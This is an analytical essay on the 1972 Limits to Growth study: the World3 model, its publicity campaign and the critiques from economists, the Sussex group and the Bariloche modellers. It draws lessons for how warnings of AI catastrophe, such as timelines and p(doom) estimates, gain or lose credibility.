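# Credibility lessons for AI catastrophe warnings from the global modeling controversies

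## What the 1972 computer model warned of, and what credibility means

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, is a book about the long-run future of the world's population and industry. The four belonged to a team of seventeen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that built World3, a computer model of the world. The book presents a dozen runs of the model, each covering the years 1900 to 2100 under different assumptions. In most runs, population and industry grow beyond what the planet can sustain and then fall steeply, a pattern the book calls overshoot and collapse. The book sold millions of copies and started a dispute, which continues today, about the model and what the book had claimed. People who now warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are in a similar position, because they too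 describe something that has not happened, and most of their audience cannot check the reasoning.

### The Club of Rome, Forrester and World2

The Club of Rome, which commissioned the work, is a private association that grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist, brought together thirty scientists, economists, businessmen and civil servants from ten countries. By 1972 the Club had about seventy members, none of them in public office. They believed that the big problems of the day, from poverty to pollution to inflation, were so entangled that traditional institutions could no longer cope with them, and they wanted to warn people early. In *History of the Club of Rome*, Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf (2026) quote Anitra Thorhaug, a marine biologist in the Club's US association, who describes the approach as "whispering into the ears of those in power". The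 work itself, however, became a bestseller.

The Club was worried but had no method until 1970, when Jay Forrester offered it a model of the whole world. Forrester was an MIT engineer who had worked on automatic control and early computers, then moved to the management school and applied the same ideas to companies and cities. Hayes (2012) writes in *Computation and the Human Predicament* that Forrester sketched the model on the flight home from a Club meeting and had a working prototype, World2, a few weeks later. The Club proposed to sponsor it, but Forrester preferred to work alone and published *World Dynamics* in 1971. Dennis Meadows, a former student of Forrester's, took on the Club's project instead. With $200,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation, his team reworked and enlarged the prototype into World3.

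### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

Both models belong to system dynamics, Forrester's way of modelling, which represents a system as stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays. Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, explains the first two with a bathtub: the water in the tub is a stock, and the water running in or out is a flow. Only its flows can change a stock. So the computer moves each stock forward in small steps, by simple bookkeeping:

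stock now = stock one step ago + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

Flows also depend on stocks, which creates feedback loops. For example, the number of births depends on the size of the population, and births add to the population.

World3 has five main variables: population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It has twelve stocks, compared with five in World2, partly because it sorts people by age. Hayes, who rewrote the program line by line, counts about 150 equations, of which only 33 deal with stocks and flows. The rest carry influences from one part of the model to another, and they need more than 400 numbers that the modellers had to look up or estimate. The model is crude by design. It treats all the world's ores and fuels as a single "resource", uses one class of long-lived poisons to represent all pollution, and does not divide the world into countries,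 so it does not distinguish rich countries from poor ones.

Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, who grow up and have children of their own. More factories turn out more machines, some of which go into new factories. Such loops produce exponential growth, or growth by a constant percentage. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives roughly the doubling time in years. World population was growing at 2.1 percent in 1970, fast enough to double in 33 years. Industrial output was growing at 7 percent and doubling in ten. Meadows and colleagues use a French riddle to show how exponential growth catches people out. A water lily that doubles in size every day will cover its pond on day 30, but it covers only half the pond on day 29.

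Balancing loops counteract growth. Some always operate, since people die and machines wear out, while others take effect only near a limit. When population outgrows the food supply, food per person falls and the death rate rises. As miners use up the rich ores, each further ton takes more capital, which leaves less for new factories. Pollution shortens lives and cuts harvests. If these loops acted without delay, growth would slow near the limit and level off below it.

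They act late. A newborn takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and because of its age structure, a population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after fertility drops below replacement. Some carcinogens take up to 20 years after leaving the factory to produce clinical symptoms. In the team's study of the insecticide DDT, if the world had begun phasing it out in 1970 and stopped using it in 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995.

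Exponential growth combined with a delayed response almost inevitably leads to overshoot. If people notice a limit and respond ten years after passing it, they will be about 10 percent over it at 1 percent annual growth, and at about double the limit at 7 percent. A slow-growing system can tolerate a delay that would wreck a fast-growing one. This is why Meadows and colleagues compare the world to a blindfolded driver who takes directions from a passenger and can stay safe only by slowing down.

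Overshoot turns into collapse when the excess population damages the resources that support it, as deer do when they overgraze their range and the soil washes away. The level that the world can sustain then drops while the population is still above it, so the population falls faster and further than it would if it only had to return to the original level.

### What happens in the runs

The standard run assumes no major change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked for the previous hundred years. Population climbs from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, roughly as it actually did. About 95 percent of the 1900 stock of resources remains in 1970, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use, but growth depletes it faster. Mining takes a rising share of capital until investment no longer makes up for wear. Industry then shrinks, and so do farming and health services,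 which have come to depend on industrial goods such as fertiliser and hospital equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as hunger and the loss of health care push up the death rate. In Hayes's plot of the same run, the collapse begins before the middle of the twenty-first century.

An obvious reply is that the team guessed too low on resources, or forgot about technology. They tried both.

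| Assumption in the run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources | Pollution, with food shortage |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new ones to a quarter per unit of output | Pollution |
| The same, plus a cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter | Food shortage, once arable land runs out |
| The same, plus a doubling of farm yields | Pollution again |
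| Perfect voluntary birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these measures together | Soil erosion, scarce resources and pollution at once, before 2100 |

Each remedy removes the limit that stopped growth in the previous run, and growth continues until it reaches the next limit. The results depend a good deal on the model applying each remedy as a single step while population and capital compound. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter lets industrial output double twice before pollution returns to its earlier level, which takes only twenty years at 7 percent annual growth. Critics soon objected to this asymmetry. *The Limits to Growth* emphasized instead that nobody in these runs limits growth on purpose.

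The remaining runs drop that assumption. Holding only population constant is not enough, because industry keeps growing until it exhausts the resources. Stopping the growth of both population and capital works for a time, but resource shortages then erode the stable state. In the stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment only replaces worn-out capital. Society also recycles, controls pollution, looks after its soil, makes goods that last and spends more on services. Population settles slightly above its level in the early 1970s. Average income is about $1,800 a head, which was then the European average and three times the world average.

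The timing of policies matters a great deal in the model. The team also ran a less drastic set of policies, with two-child families and a ceiling on industrial output per person, once starting in 1975 and once starting in 2000. The run with the later start uses about as many resources during the 25-year delay as the earlier one uses in 125 years.

### The three conclusions, and the "if"

The authors set out their findings near the front of the book. In substance they are these:

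1. If population, industry, food output, pollution and the use of resources keep growing as they were, the world will reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years", that is, by about 2072. The most probable result is "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".
2. People can change these trends and bring about "ecological and economic stability that is sustainable far into the future". They could design that state so that it meets everyone's basic material needs and gives everyone an equal chance to develop their abilities.
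3. If they choose to aim for this, the sooner they start, the better their chances.

The first conclusion is conditional, and its hundred years are an outer bound. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) adds that the exact timing of events in the standard run "is not meaningful". Even the Club of Rome, the book's sponsor, has been imprecise about the date. The summary on its page for the book says the earth probably cannot support such growth "much beyond the year 2100, if that long", which is a generation later. The book does contain more exact-looking numbers in a table of resource lifetimes. The table gives each mineral an exponential index, which is the number of years a known reserve would last if its use kept growing at a constant percentage rate. But World3 itself has only one generalised resource.

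Whether any of this amounts to a prediction depends on how predictions differ from projections and scenarios. Suppose you put $100 in a bank account at 7 percent interest. "If the rate holds and nobody touches the account, it will contain about $200 in ten years" is a projection. It follows from stated assumptions, so it stays true even if you empty the account tomorrow. "You lose your job in the third year and live off your savings" is a scenario, one possible course of events that may be worth thinking through even if it is not the most likely. "There will be $200 in this account ten years from now" is a prediction, and it will be wrong if you empty the account. Saying there is a 60 percent chance of that balance is also a prediction.

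Meadows and colleagues insisted several times that their graphs were not predictions, and they deliberately left off the vertical scales. They considered each run valid only up to the point where growth stops, since they could not tell how people would behave in a collapse. They did claim to know the general shape of the curves, just as you can be sure that a ball thrown into the air will rise, slow down and fall, but would need far more information to know how high it will go. They were confident because changing the numbers rarely changed the shape. For instance, they had next to no data on how pollution affects length of life, so they tried several curves, found that the model behaved in much the same way, and settled on a cautious guess. This was a small sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's assumptions, one by one or together, to see how much the result changes.

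Hayes rejects the disclaimers, objecting that the book is "full of blunt statements about the future". The objection has some merit, because the book also says that without a major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which is a strong claim even with its condition. The disclaimers are probably best read as covering dates and quantities but not the overall shape of the projections. Readers who concluded that MIT expected a collapse unless the world changed course had understood the book, but those who took away a firm date, or forgot the "if", had not. It is harder to say how much the authors are to blame for that misreading. In the 2022 anniversary essay *50 years of limits to growth*, a computational social scientist shows little patience with later reinterpretations of the book and argues that scientists have to take words at face value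 "because that is what the public does".

### Believed, right, acted on

A warning is credible when a given audience believes it. The definition includes the audience because audiences judge a warning on different information, so one may believe it while another does not. A specialist can read the equations, an official can ask advisers, and most other people rely on a newspaper account and their impression of who is talking.

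People can believe a bad forecast and dismiss a good one, and they have to decide whether to believe a warning that runs to 2072 long before the evidence is in. Even if they believe it, they may not act on it. In the commentary that closes the book, the Club's executive committee wrote that serious discussion of where to start could begin only once a large body of scientific, political and popular opinion had accepted the message. The committee expected the work after that to be slow and painful.

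Acting on a warning also makes it harder to judge whether the warning was sound. The committee wanted to warn of crises so that people could prevent them. If such a warning works, people change the trends that the projection assumed would continue, so the absence of a collapse cannot show whether the projection was sound. A disaster that people averted looks much like one that was never coming, and either could in principle produce a false-alarm effect, in which people trust warnings less, or respond to them less, after earlier ones have not come true.

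### What warnings about AI rest on

Warnings of AI catastrophe rest on a mixture of trend extrapolation, expert judgement and scenario models, rather than on one set of equations that everybody argues about, as with World3. To extrapolate a trend, forecasters take something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a system, and project its growth forward. For expert judgement, they ask researchers or practised forecasters for dates and probabilities. To build a scenario model, they state assumptions, such as how much AI will speed up its own development, and work out what follows. The 2025 forecast AI 2027 is an example.

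Meadows and colleagues thought extrapolation most useful over short spans, and for quantities that other trends do not much influence. AI progress fits that description badly because it depends on money, chips, electricity and increasingly on AI itself. Expert judgement comes from what Forrester calls mental models. He thought these hold a great deal of information about the parts of a system, but that people are unreliable at working out from them how the whole will behave over time.

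Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability are called timelines. A forecaster may summarize one by its median year, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, or by its modal year, the single most likely year. The two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each year, starting next year, the event has a 10 percent chance of happening if it has not happened already. The probability that it happens next year is 10 percent, the year after 9 percent, and the year after that about 8 percent, so next year is the modal year. But the cumulative probability does not pass 50 percent until the seventh year, which is the median. If the forecaster publishes the modal year and the event does not happen that year, many readers will count a failed prediction, even though the forecaster gave a 90 percent chance that it would not happen then.

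The other number in common use is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is less precise than it looks, because people apply it to different time spans and differ on what counts as comparable to extinction. Some also assume that governments and companies will carry on as they are, while others allow for a change of course. Two people who both say 20 percent may therefore disagree a good deal, and a listener cannot tell unless they state their assumptions.

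## Historical records: how the report was launched and attacked

The first readers of *The Limits to Growth* had its results but not the workings, much like someone who hears a p(doom) without the reasoning behind it. The team published World3's equations only in 1974, more than two years after the book. Nobody forced the team to publish in this order, but the Club of Rome was in a hurry, and historians can trace in some detail how that hurry shaped the book and its reception.

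### From a brochure to a bestseller

Before the Club turned to Forrester, the systems scientist Hasan Ozbekhan had drafted a much broader programme for it that called for a new method. The Volkswagen Foundation would not fund the programme unless he simplified it drastically. In July 1970 Forrester hosted Peccei and several colleagues at MIT to teach them system dynamics. Vieille Blanchard (2011), in *Les limites à la croissance dans un monde global*, describes how the Club's own methodologists reacted. Erich Jantsch broke with the group after a day because he did not think the approach solid enough. When Peccei chose it anyway, Ozbekhan asked for time to think, walked out, came back ten minutes later to call the project a load of crap, and gave up his membership. Peccei told the meeting that the time left to deal with the crisis was a matter of years, not decades, and he wanted something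 that would get the public's attention soon, even if the model was imperfect.

The popular book began as a brochure. In April 1971 the team presented its first results to the Club in Quebec, and many members could not understand how the model worked. Dennis Meadows asked his wife Donella, a biophysicist on the team, to write ten pages of explanation. The brochure grew to about a hundred pages as she answered questions and objections from members. The team then decided to make it a book for general readers, and Peccei insisted on publishing without waiting for the technical report.

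The team presented its findings at meetings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro in the summer of 1971, and that July the *Denver Post* ran a story about a computer-generated warning on pollution. Hecox (1976) records in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that Club members discussed the results with the press before the book came out, so *Time* and the *New York Times* covered the findings in January 1972. That same month the British magazine *The Ecologist*, which seems to have had advance copies, used the argument in a manifesto, *Blueprint for Survival*.

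Potomac Associates, a newly formed research organisation in Washington, published the report. It hired an editor and an illustrator to rework Donella Meadows's draft, and then a public relations firm. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page on 27 February. On 2 March Dennis Meadows presented the findings to 250 invited guests and the press at the Smithsonian Institution, at a symposium that the Xerox Corporation paid for. The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023), which draws on four years of archive work and interviews for a podcast, says the event was first planned as a meeting of a few dozen scientists. *Science* headlined its article "Hard Sell for a Computer View of Doomsday".

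The aggressive promotion worked. Seefried (2011) reports in *Towards The Limits to Growth?* that the book was the subject of at least twenty television programmes and fifty conferences within eighteen months. Her sources give conflicting sales figures. Dennis Meadows cited 2.5 million copies by autumn 1973, while the Club later claimed about twelve million in all.

### Judging a model without its equations

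Hecox, an economist at Colorado College, argued that publishing in this order weakened the study's effect on scientists. He found that reactions at the symposium followed people's professions. Politicians were worried but would endorse only further study. Businessmen doubted the evidence that growth had to end. Environmentalists welcomed the study as hard proof of what they had been saying for years. Economists saw the book as another version of Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population outgrows its food supply, which they thought progress had repeatedly refuted. Very few attendees had read the book carefully. They relied on the press releases, Dennis Meadows's talk and the discussion that followed, and Hecox attributed their verdicts mainly to "intuition and professional prejudice".

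Even careful readers could learn only so much about the model from the book, which describes the links between variables in words and a diagram, without equations. The team promised to release the full documentation shortly but took more than two and a half years to do so. A few critics, including a group at the University of Sussex, obtained drafts. By mid-1972 the popular press was losing interest just as scientific criticism was growing, so most people who had heard the warning heard little of the criticism. Hecox adds that the team members never publicly explained the delay. This left them open to the charge that they wanted publicity without scrutiny, and to the suspicion that they were repairing the model before their critics could see it.

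Publishing the equations with *The Limits to Growth* would probably not have saved World3 from rejection, though it would have deprived critics of an easy complaint. Forrester's *World Dynamics*, issued by a little-known publisher in 1971, printed the whole of World2 in 127 lines of code, and Hecox considers its essential structure and conclusions the same as those of *The Limits to Growth*. The public hardly noticed it, and scientists attacked almost every aspect of it in their journals. The comparison is a little unfair to the later book, because Forrester documented his numbers worse. Vieille Blanchard found only about a dozen items in his bibliography, most of them by himself, Peccei or Meadows, and no data sources, whereas *The Limits to Growth* has 52 references, many to official bodies.

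The comparison also weakens the critics' excuse, because anyone who wanted to examine the reasoning in March 1972 could have started with World2, as the economist William Nordhaus did in his 1973 attack.

Hecox did not think the publicity was simply a mistake. He believed that the world needed a jolt, and that delivering it was perhaps worth the authors' loss of scientific respectability. He also believed that the publicity provoked a more concerted response from critics than a quiet technical report would have.

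### What the computer added and what it cost

Seefried, who worked in British and German archives, thinks computer simulation gave the warning an almost mathematical authority. Meadows and colleagues encouraged this when they wrote that a computer could trace the consequences of their assumptions "without error". This is true of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are right, and the two are easy to confuse.

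Some well-informed people were impressed. In July 1971 Alan Cottrell, chief scientific adviser to the British government, wrote to two senior colleagues that Forrester's approach was the most important development of its kind since Keynes's *General Theory* (1936). He then invited Dennis Meadows to London. Karl Steinbuch, a German professor of communications technology who had been a technological optimist, declared that growth had hit an insuperable limit. Seefried notes the paradox that the book offered little hope of a technical way out, yet owed much of its authority to people's trust in a machine.

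Critics targeted the computer. The Sussex group complained of "computer fetishism", by which they meant treating a model as more valid than the human ideas that went into it, and one of its members, Christopher Freeman, called his essay *Malthus with a Computer*. The economist Carl Kaysen's review was titled *The Computer That Printed Out W\*O\*L\*F\**. Even Robert Jungk, a German futurist who admired the simulations, objected that the authors had relied on the computer as "a well-nigh infallible oracle" and neglected imagination. Popular accounts still attributed the forecast to the computer. Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) reports the complaint that the equations for the biological effects of pollutants rested largely on opinion, along with Dennis Meadows's reply that the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970. Readers who had believed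 the curves because a computer drew them had reason to stop believing them once they learned that people had guessed some of the numbers.

In *The Two Limits Debates*, Eastin, Grundmann and Prakash (2010) find the same technocratic approach to policy in the later debate over climate change and think it leads to similar pitfalls.

### The early welcome

Politicians received the book more warmly than its later reputation suggests. Elliot Richardson, who ran health and education policy in President Nixon's cabinet, called the study "too thoughtful, too thorough" to brush aside, because underestimating the danger would be disastrous. He pointed out that countries such as the United States prepared for far less likely disasters. This is a good reason to act on a warning without being convinced by it, since a small chance of a very large loss can justify some expense. Richardson commissioned his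 own inquiry into the limits to growth. By the time it was finished, he had resigned over Watergate and the backlash had badly damaged the book's reputation.

In Europe, Sicco Mansholt of the European Commission enthusiastically drew policy proposals from the book. The New York Review of Books reported in the 1970s that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then French finance minister, had convened an international meeting on growth. The West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, thought that talk of zero growth mocked the poor, but he accepted that purely quantitative growth did damage, and his party put "quality of life" in the title of its 1972 manifesto. Richard von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the opposition Christian Democrats, called economic growth a dependent variable, not an absolute value.

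Those who welcomed the warnings often changed the message. In Britain, Edward Heath's government responded to Forrester's book and *Blueprint for Survival* by setting up an interministerial committee on world trends. The committee worried about population growth in developing countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials. Seefried found that criticism of growth played no part in its work.

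Other allies wanted far more than the authors did. *The Ecologist* hoped for a society of small communes under a state that would impose population controls. Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democrat who later co-founded the German Greens, was prepared to accept a dictatorship if survival required one. Being associated with such views cannot have helped the warning. *Time* called the idea of a world without growth "as chilling as the doomsday prophecy" itself. Hecox reasonably comments that an unpleasant remedy may still be necessary, but many critics went from disliking the remedy to doubting the diagnosis.

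### The economists

Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross wrote the best-known early review of the report, in the *New York Times* of 2 April 1972. They accepted simulation as a method, noting that engineers had simulated thousands of Apollo rocket flights before the rocket was built. But economists had a spotty record of simulating even national income and inflation over short periods, and the report's team proposed to simulate the entire world for more than a century. The reviewers summed up the report as a rediscovery of "Garbage In, Garbage Out", the programmers' rule that a computer's results are no better than its inputs. They also suspected a hidden agenda of stopping growth. They wrongly claimed that all the simulations end in collapse, although the report includes a stabilised run.

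Wilfred Beckerman attacked the book in his inaugural lecture at University College London, calling it "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense". His main complaint was that it ignored prices. Jacobs and Likaj (2022) restate the argument as a general claim that growth corrects itself, because scarcity raises a resource's price, which leads people to use it more efficiently or replace it and inventors to find cleaner and better methods. When copper becomes more expensive, for example, mining companies look for more of it, scrap dealers collect more, manufacturers use less, and eventually somebody finds a substitute. Julian Simon later took this further in *The Ultimate Resource*, arguing that copper would never run out because human ingenuity determines what counts as a resource. People had worried about timber for ships since the sixteenth century, until shipbuilders switched to iron and then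 steel.

The price argument is a good answer to the standard run, in which dwindling resources end growth. It works less well for the runs in which resources are plentiful and pollution ends growth. A mine owner can charge more for copper as it becomes scarce, but no one owns the air, so polluting it does not become more expensive unless a government sets a price. Some critics expected pollution to fall. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, told the launch audience that pollution was a matter of "poor housekeeping" and that companies were busy dealing with it.

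Henry Wallich of Yale also called the book nonsense, but he conceded its central point that growth could not go on for ever. He disagreed about when it should stop and who should decide. He wanted growth to end naturally, because he thought technology could solve the problems the book described only if growth continued, and that stopping too early would condemn billions of people to permanent poverty.

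### Business, the Church and the left

*Cassandra's curse* (Bardi, 2011) reports that in 1997 the Italian economist Giorgio Nebbia listed four groups hostile to the book: economists, business, the Catholic Church and the political left. Nebbia thought the economists were protecting their position as advisers.

Business leaders were on both sides of the dispute. Businesses had an obvious interest in growth, and businessmen at the Smithsonian were sceptical. But an industrialist had founded the Club of Rome, its members included other business leaders, and Xerox paid for the launch.

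There is less evidence about the Church. According to Nebbia, it resented the suggestion that overpopulation was a major cause of the world's problems. This is plausible, since the book treats birth control as part of the solution, but Bardi cites no church document, and other Christians were receptive. E. F. Schumacher drew on both Catholic social doctrine and *The Limits to Growth* in *Small Is Beautiful*, his 1973 bestseller against the pursuit of ever more growth.

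Much of the criticism from the left concerned who was behind the report. The German essayist Hans Magnus Enzensberger observed that the entrepreneurs of the Club could afford to question growth. Gerhard Kade, a neo-Marxist economist, thought they were doing so to protect the wealth of the upper classes. The French Communist Party rejected the book outright. Science for the People's *The Limits to Capitalist Growth* credited the MIT team with an ambitious attempt to get beyond extrapolation, but noted that the team's method had been applied to corporations and urban planning before "world management". These critics objected that the model left out power and distribution, so that a crisis of one economic system appeared as a crisis of mankind.

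Others on the left were more welcoming. Erhard Eppler, a leading Social Democrat, took up the book's argument in his case for "free democratic socialism". The futurist Ossip Flechtheim criticised the authors for neglecting politics but thought they had made an uncomfortable truth clear.

### The Bariloche model

Many delegates from poor countries rejected the book's conclusions at the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm in June 1972. Mahbub ul Haq, whose critique appeared in a journal of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, argued that birth rates were already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. He also objected that World3 made lower birth rates depend largely on industrial growth, and so ruled out reducing birth rates through vigorous programmes in countries that were still poor.

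A group at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina responded to the MIT work with its own model. Amílcar Herrera, a geologist, directed the group, which included mathematicians, economists and sociologists. They had learned of the MIT work at a Club of Rome meeting in Rio de Janeiro and thought it expressed the worries of rich countries. They argued that the catastrophe was already happening for two-thirds of humanity, in the form of hunger and poverty, and that its causes were social and political, not physical.

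The MIT team gave World3 rules for how the world behaves and ran it forward to see what would happen. The Bariloche team started from a goal, an egalitarian world society that produces for need rather than profit, and asked whether the earth could support it. At each step, their model divides resources among food, housing, education and other uses to maximize life expectancy at birth. The team chose life expectancy over national income because life expectancy depends heavily on how evenly a society meets basic needs. The model also calculates population growth, which slows as people live better.

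Dennis Meadows summarised the group's work in 1981 as showing that the developing world could meet everyone's basic needs shortly after 2000. That result concerns what is materially possible if societies reorganise completely, and it includes no estimate of how likely they are to do so. World3 has the opposite bias, since its standard run assumes that societies will not reorganise at all.

The Club sponsored the project at first, and Peccei supported it, though many members found its politics too radical. The book appeared in English as *Catastrophe or New Society?* in 1976, the year a military coup drove many of its authors into exile. It influenced the International Labour Organization's policy of putting basic needs first. Its history shows that people could distrust *The Limits to Growth* without distrusting computer models, since these critics objected to what the MIT team had chosen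 to model and used a computer model to make their case.

### Why belief faded

The study's weaknesses do not explain its early rejection very well. Wallich, Beckerman and the *New York Times* reviewers gave their verdicts in the first half of 1972, before the technical report was available, so most of the early rejection cannot have come from checking World3. The reviewers may still have been right. The later technical critiques from Sussex and from Nordhaus support the view that the study was weak, and Hayes, who was fascinated by the book as a young journalist, came to regard the model as "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

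Bardi blames misrepresentation for the book's bad reputation. He denies that people laughed it off when it appeared, and says opinion turned against it over some two decades. The oil crisis of the 1970s seemed to confirm the warning. Many people took the crisis for the catastrophe that the authors had predicted, so when oil became cheap again in the 1980s, they thought the prediction had failed. From 1989, a false list of the book's failed predictions destroyed what was left of its reputation.

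Bardi suspects that the attacks on the report were organised, though he admits that "we have no data" to show it. He recalls a similar response to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. When the *New Yorker* serialised it, the American chemical manufacturers' association called a meeting to discuss how to correct the public's view. Bardi also complains that the journal that published Nordhaus's attack refused to print a rebuttal. Forrester's reply did appear in *Policy Sciences* in 1974, but presumably reached different readers.

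The book had lost much of its political influence well before 1989, which is a problem for Bardi's account. Seefried dates the change to the mid-1970s, when the oil crisis turned into a recession and voters and unions began to associate zero growth with unemployment. Politicians kept using softer phrases such as "qualitative growth" and later "sustainability". Although misquotation is a good explanation for the ridicule of the book in the 1990s, it doesn't explain well why governments had stopped talking about an end to growth fifteen years earlier.

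A third explanation comes from Francis Sandbach's 1978 retrospective, *The Rise and Fall of the Limits to Growth Debate*, which concluded that optimism had won and that the scientific arguments on either side had "played only a small part" in which view people accepted. In 2010 Nørgård, Peet and Ragnarsdóttir, who defend the book, made a partisan version of the same point, arguing that its critics derailed the debate because they could not imagine that two centuries of growth might run into limits. Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, thought both sides were fighting over the wrong question. He wrote that growth indisputably has ultimate limits, but that the claim that strict physical limits were close was "unproven and unprovable". If he was right, people had little besides temperament and profession on which to base their views about how close those limits were.

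Much of the record fits this third view. Hecox could nearly predict people's opinions at the symposium from their occupations. Vieille Blanchard found that European politicians adopted or rejected the conclusions with little interest in how the team had reached them. The modellers had their own outlooks too. Citing Brian Bloomfield's 1986 study, Vieille Blanchard describes *World Dynamics* as largely an application of ideas that Forrester had already worked out for cities. Yet the goal changed from growth in the city model, where stagnation was the danger, to equilibrium in the world model, where growth was the danger.

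Still, some people did change their minds. Steinbuch abandoned his optimism. Peccei had shown little opposition to industrial growth before 1970. A colleague recalled that the first model runs at MIT influenced Peccei deeply, though they also confirmed fears he already had.

Seefried compares how West Germany and Britain received the same book in the same year, which is the closest thing to an experiment in these histories. West Germans argued about it with more fear and more ideology, and their debate contributed to the founding of a lasting Green party. In Britain, scientists were quicker to attack the method, and the Labour movement was preoccupied with strikes and jobs. Since the text was the same, the difference must lie in the audiences, but the two countries differed in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which differences mattered.

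Documents are good evidence of who knew what and when. Cottrell's letter is better evidence of what he believed than a speech would be, because he didn't have to please the public. Documents are much weaker evidence of why millions of other people believed the warning or stopped believing it. Sales figures include people who bought the book to attack it, and press cuttings record the views of people who write for newspapers. Neither Seefried nor Bardi cites a survey that asked the same readers what they thought in 1972 and again after the oil price fell.

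## Technical audits of the model and the authors' replies

Thirteen researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit were the first outsiders to examine World3 closely. In July 1972, four months after the launch, they invited Dennis and Donella Meadows to visit. The Meadowses gave them technical reports on the model more than two years before the public could read the full documentation.

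MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, reconstructs what followed. Dennis Meadows left thinking that his hosts broadly agreed with him, but they had concluded that their guests "would prefer frank and professional criticism to flattery". Within a year the hosts published fourteen chapters of criticism, as *Thinking about the Future* in Britain and then as *Models of Doom* elsewhere. The second version included a 24-page reply from the MIT team, "A Response to Sussex". Hecox thought exchanges like this came closest to the open debate that scientists expect.

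### What the Sussex group found

The group went through the model one subsystem at a time, asking what evidence supported each relationship and what would happen under other assumptions. Two of its members, Cole and Curnow, found no firm data on how pollution, farming and industry affect one another and concluded that "any relationship assumed in the model must be arbitrary". They blamed this on the state of the world's statistics, not on the MIT team.

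Marstrand and Sinclair objected that the model treated all pollutants as one substance spread over the whole world. Real pollution is usually worst in particular places, and people who live beside a filthy river tend to demand a cleanup. A global average hides the local crises that would prompt this response.

But Christopher Freeman, the economist who introduced the book, wrote that technical change was "at the heart of our differences". When the group assumed continuous technical progress in farming, the limits to food production moved past 2100, where the model's runs ended. When they assumed it in every sector, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. They still accepted that growth had physical limits, but they thought these less pressing than the MIT team did and worried more about slow development in poor countries.

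The Sussex authors also disagreed about how to interpret the MIT work. Sinclair thought the MIT approach ruled out reducing the danger through better social control. Harvey Simmons thought it stressed the need for political solutions. William Page read the forecasts as showing what could happen if nobody acted, which is the reading the MIT team intended.

The MIT team replied that Sussex was attacking "the straw man of perfection". The team argued that governments make decisions with long-term effects every day, so they should use the best model available instead of waiting for a perfect one. It also complained that the critics had offered no alternative model and had not specified which social and technical changes would make continued growth possible.

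This is a reasonable answer to a demand for better data, but a poor one to the finding that another plausible assumption about technology removes the collapse. A critic can show that a result depends on an assumption without building a whole new model. The Sussex group also had a double standard. As MacNeil points out, its members wanted precise evidence of the harm pollution does but took continuous technical progress largely on faith.

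### Steps or steady improvement

Allen Kneese and Ronald Riker of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, raised the objection about technology before the US Congress in 1973. They testified that the MIT team had biased its results by letting population, factories and pollution all grow exponentially in the model runs, while technologies for stretching resources or cleaning up pollution improved only in separate steps, if at all.

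A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose industrial output grows by 3 percent a year and each unit of output causes a fixed amount of pollution. Engineers then find a way to cut the pollution per unit to a quarter, once. Total pollution also falls to a quarter, but it climbs back as output grows, and it reaches its old level when output has quadrupled:

years gained = ln(4) / 0.03 ≈ 46

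If engineers instead cut pollution per unit by 3 percent every year, the improvement offsets the growth, and total pollution stays level as long as the cuts continue.

| Years from the start | Output | Total pollution after a one-off fourfold cut | Total pollution with steady 3% improvement | Pollution per unit that the steady path requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
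| 46 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1/20 |
| 130 | 49 | 12 | 1 | 1/49 |

For the first 46 years the one-off cut gives the cleaner world. After that the steady path is better, and the gap keeps widening.

Hecox reports that critics questioned why the MIT team had cut pollution per unit of output only to a quarter. A deeper cut would have changed less than they hoped. Cutting it to a fortieth offsets 123 years of growth in output instead of 46, because each further halving adds only 23 years. As long as output keeps growing exponentially, it eventually overtakes any single cut. The critics were therefore right on their most important point, that the technical remedies in *The Limits to Growth* failed partly because the team chose to represent them as single steps.

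The last column of the table shows why the MIT team was still reluctant to assume steady improvement. To keep pollution constant from 1970 to 2100, engineers would have to cut pollution per unit of output about fiftyfold, and they could never fall behind for long. The team's reply to Sussex described technology as "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed". Somebody has to notice a problem, pay for the research and replace the old equipment, and the new equipment may cause problems of its own. The team added, a little sarcastically, that exponential growth naturally becomes possible once you put "exponential technologies" into the model.

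In their 2004 update, the authors explained that the 1972 model had included health care, birth control, agricultural improvement, and the discovery and substitution of resources from the start. They did not consider recycling, pollution control, erosion control or unconventional increases in farm yields well enough established for everyone who could afford them to adopt them, so they let the user switch these on at any date, in a single step.

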